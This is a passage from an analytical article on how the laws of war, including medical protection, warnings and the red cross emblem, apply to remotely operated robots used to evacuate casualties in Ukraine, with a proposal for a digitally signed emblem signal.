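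Military observation also counts as a harmful act, which is awkward for remotely driven robots because their operators need video to steer them. If an operator notices a Russian position on the way to a casualty and passes its location to an artillery unit, he has used a medical vehicle to gather tactical intelligence. An evacuation robot could therefore lose its protection without carrying a weapon or changing in appearance.

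Protection ends only if the misuse continues after the other side has given a warning. The warning must describe the misuse in enough detail for someone to investigate it and, where appropriate, set a reasonable deadline. Some military manuals drop the warning requirement when troops are under fire. Gillard thinks the enemy should let a vehicle carrying both weapons and wounded people finish its journey if it poses no immediate threat.

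Gillard found no reports of warnings before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar. Giving a warning is even harder with a robot, because if an ambulance poses an immediate threat, the warning goes to the crew on board, and a robot has no crew. The enemy could radio or telephone the army that operates the robot, but a message from a Russian drone pilot is unlikely to reach the right Ukrainian operator within the few minutes that matter. Soldiers at a checkpoint can also search an ambulance and remove any weapons, but a drone pilot cannot.

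A vehicle that loses its medical protection does not automatically become a lawful target. Gillard writes mainly about civilian care, and a civilian ambulance that loses this protection becomes an ordinary civilian object. The enemy may attack it only if it is contributing effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. An army's robot has less protection because, without its medical status, it is a military vehicle, which the enemy may normally attack.

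The treaties do not specify when protection returns. Gillard argues that the loss should last only as long as the harmful act. But if one organisation's vehicles repeatedly carry weapons, she expects the enemy to stop trusting the whole fleet.

### The wounded keep their own protection

Wounded people on board are protected whatever the vehicle's status. Anyone, soldier or civilian, who needs medical care and refrains from hostile acts counts as wounded, and both sides must respect and protect them at all times. A wounded soldier on an ammunition robot has the same protection as one in a marked ambulance, but would lose it if he started shooting.

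An attacker must never aim at the wounded person. If the robot itself is a lawful target, the attacker may in some cases still strike it, but must count the expected death of the person on board and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Destroying a single cargo robot returning from the front with only a casualty aboard brings little advantage, so an attacker who knows about the casualty would find the strike hard to justify. An attacker who doesn't know will leave the casualty out of the calculation.

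### Three robots under these rules

A MAUL that a medical battalion uses only for casualties should qualify as a medical transport, even though the manufacturer offers a weapon station for it, because the rule concerns what the vehicle is assigned to do. The battalion has to keep that assignment exclusive. If it sent the robot out with batteries for a drone crew and brought a casualty back, the outward trip would not be medical.

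The robot in Pokrovsk was a lawful target while it was delivering mines. On the way back it could have been a temporary medical transport, if it carried only the wounded man and a competent authority had assigned it to that task. An operator who redirects a robot on his own initiative may not meet the second condition, and lawyers could disagree about whether a quick agreement over the radio is enough. Ukraine does not break the law by switching roles this way, because the robot had no medical protection to abuse on the way out. But the Russian pilot sees the same robot on the same road, and the law gives him no way to know that its status changed at the unloading point.

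Suppose instead that soldiers lift a casualty onto a robot with a mounted machine gun. The robot is not exclusively medical, so it has no special protection, and the medical rules do not require the enemy to warn before attacking it. The exception for light personal weapons would not help, because a remotely operated gun turret is neither personal nor there to protect patients. The casualty is still protected, but he is lying on a robot the enemy has good reason to destroy. Removing the gun first, if there is time, would improve his legal position, but an enemy pilot might not notice that it was gone.

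The same reasoning applies to the soldiers who walked with the K-2 robot to protect wounded civilians. They may have deterred or shot down a drone, but as able-bodied fighters they were lawful targets, so they could also have drawn an attack towards the civilians.

### What the red cross emblem does

The red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white background helps soldiers recognise medical vehicles. The law protects a qualifying vehicle even if it has no markings. A party may display the emblem only on qualifying vehicles that a competent authority has authorised to carry it.

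A cargo robot that carries a casualty once should not have a permanent red cross on it, because carrying ammunition under the emblem the next day would be misuse. Using the emblem to get close enough to kill or injure an enemy is far more serious and a grave breach of Additional Protocol I.

The emblem also makes a vehicle easier to see, which is dangerous when the enemy ignores the protection it signals. Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended removing the emblem from medical staff after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel. In Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, an FPV drone flew straight into a parked Ukrainian Red Cross vehicle and destroyed it after volunteers had left to give first aid to an injured person. None of the organisation's people were hurt, and it condemned the attack as one on clearly marked vehicles.

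An evacuation robot loses more concealment than an ambulance does by displaying the emblem. Shtrul said that robots are harder to see than larger vehicles, easier to hide under trees and less visible to thermal cameras because they produce less heat. A large white panel with a red cross would cancel part of that advantage. An army can reasonably leave the emblem off, as some do with camouflaged medical posts near the front, but the enemy then has even less evidence that the robot is evacuating the wounded.

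### Emblems that machines could read

An annex to Additional Protocol I already provides for light, radio and electronic signals that identify medical units and transports. The ICRC is also studying whether a digital emblem is technically feasible. The emblem would mark the digital infrastructure of medical facilities so that anyone attacking a computer network could recognise and avoid it.

That project concerns networks, and a signal for rescue robots would extend it. One possible design is a short coded message, digitally signed to show who authorised it, that a robot transmits only while carrying a casualty. An operator could switch the signal on when the wounded person is loaded and off when the robot returns to hauling ammunition, so it would suit a robot that changes role between trips better than paint or any other marking now in use.

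Like Remote ID, the signal would reveal the sender's position, and only an enemy who respects the emblem would use that information to avoid an attack. Most FPV pilots fly by video and have no receiver for such a message. The guidance modules that now steer some drones in the last seconds of flight could in principle check for the signal and break off the attack, but an army would have to accept some extra weight and expense to spare its opponent's casualties.

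A signature would prove who sent the signal but not what the robot was carrying. Someone would still have to supervise the signal's use, and states supervise the painted emblem poorly. A 2024 meeting of experts concluded that most states have not made clear which authority authorises and supervises the emblem in wartime. An earlier Red Cross study found no case of a government authority stepping in to stop misuse by a civilian facility. If one side used the signal a few times to protect ammunition runs, the other would probably stop honouring it.

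### Weighing protection against lives saved

Ukrainian units accept the loss of protection because they need the robots. Ukraine has an 80 percent shortage of armoured medical evacuation vehicles, according to *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026). A brigade that buys cargo robots can also use them to evacuate people, and the nearest one may be minutes away. The paratrooper near Kupiansk might well have died waiting for a dedicated evacuation robot.

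Operation HVER provides a rough estimate of how much the extra robots improve the chance of success. Four of the seven came from other units, so the medical battalion presumably had three of its own to send. One trip in seven succeeded. If every trip had that chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* robots gets through would be 1 − (6/7)^*n*, which is 37 percent for three robots and 66 percent for seven.

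If the battalion had only its own three robots, but they were strictly medical and the enemy recognised them as such, protection would have to raise each trip's chance of success from 14 percent to about 30 percent to reach the same 66 percent. That is unlikely on this route. Mines, which an emblem cannot stop, destroyed some of the six robots. Shtrul's account of Russian troops firing at anything that moves also gives little reason to expect that they would have held their fire.

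The numbers come from one exceptionally difficult rescue, and real trips are not independent, because both the crews and the people shooting at them learn the route. But on an easier route where four trips in five succeed, three robots already give a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, and borrowed robots add almost nothing. A brigade there could keep its medical robots separate with little added risk to the wounded.

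Mixing roles also endangers people who did not choose it. Russian soldiers who have seen a robot arrive with a bomb have a reason to shoot at the next one before they know what it is carrying, even though it may be carrying a 77-year-old woman. In a future war, an army that tried to obey the law would face the same uncertainty if its opponent used one model of robot for everything, and some of its mistakes would kill people it wanted to spare.

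Units can reduce this problem without giving up their cargo robots. They can keep the most heavily armed ones out of evacuation except in an emergency, empty a robot completely before loading anyone, and have an officer order and log the change to medical use so that the return trip has a better claim to medical status. Gillard recommends that states specify who assigns medical vehicles and who deals with abuse. For Ukraine, that might mean letting a duty officer in each brigade assign them by radio in seconds.

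The capsule may also help. The article on MAUL suggests that it could outlast the vehicle, because its builders or others could fit it to different robots. If brigades used capsules only for casualties, a pilot could learn to tell from the shape what a robot was carrying. They would have to keep ammunition out of the capsule on every trip, even when a unit under attack is short of shells and the capsule is the only space left.
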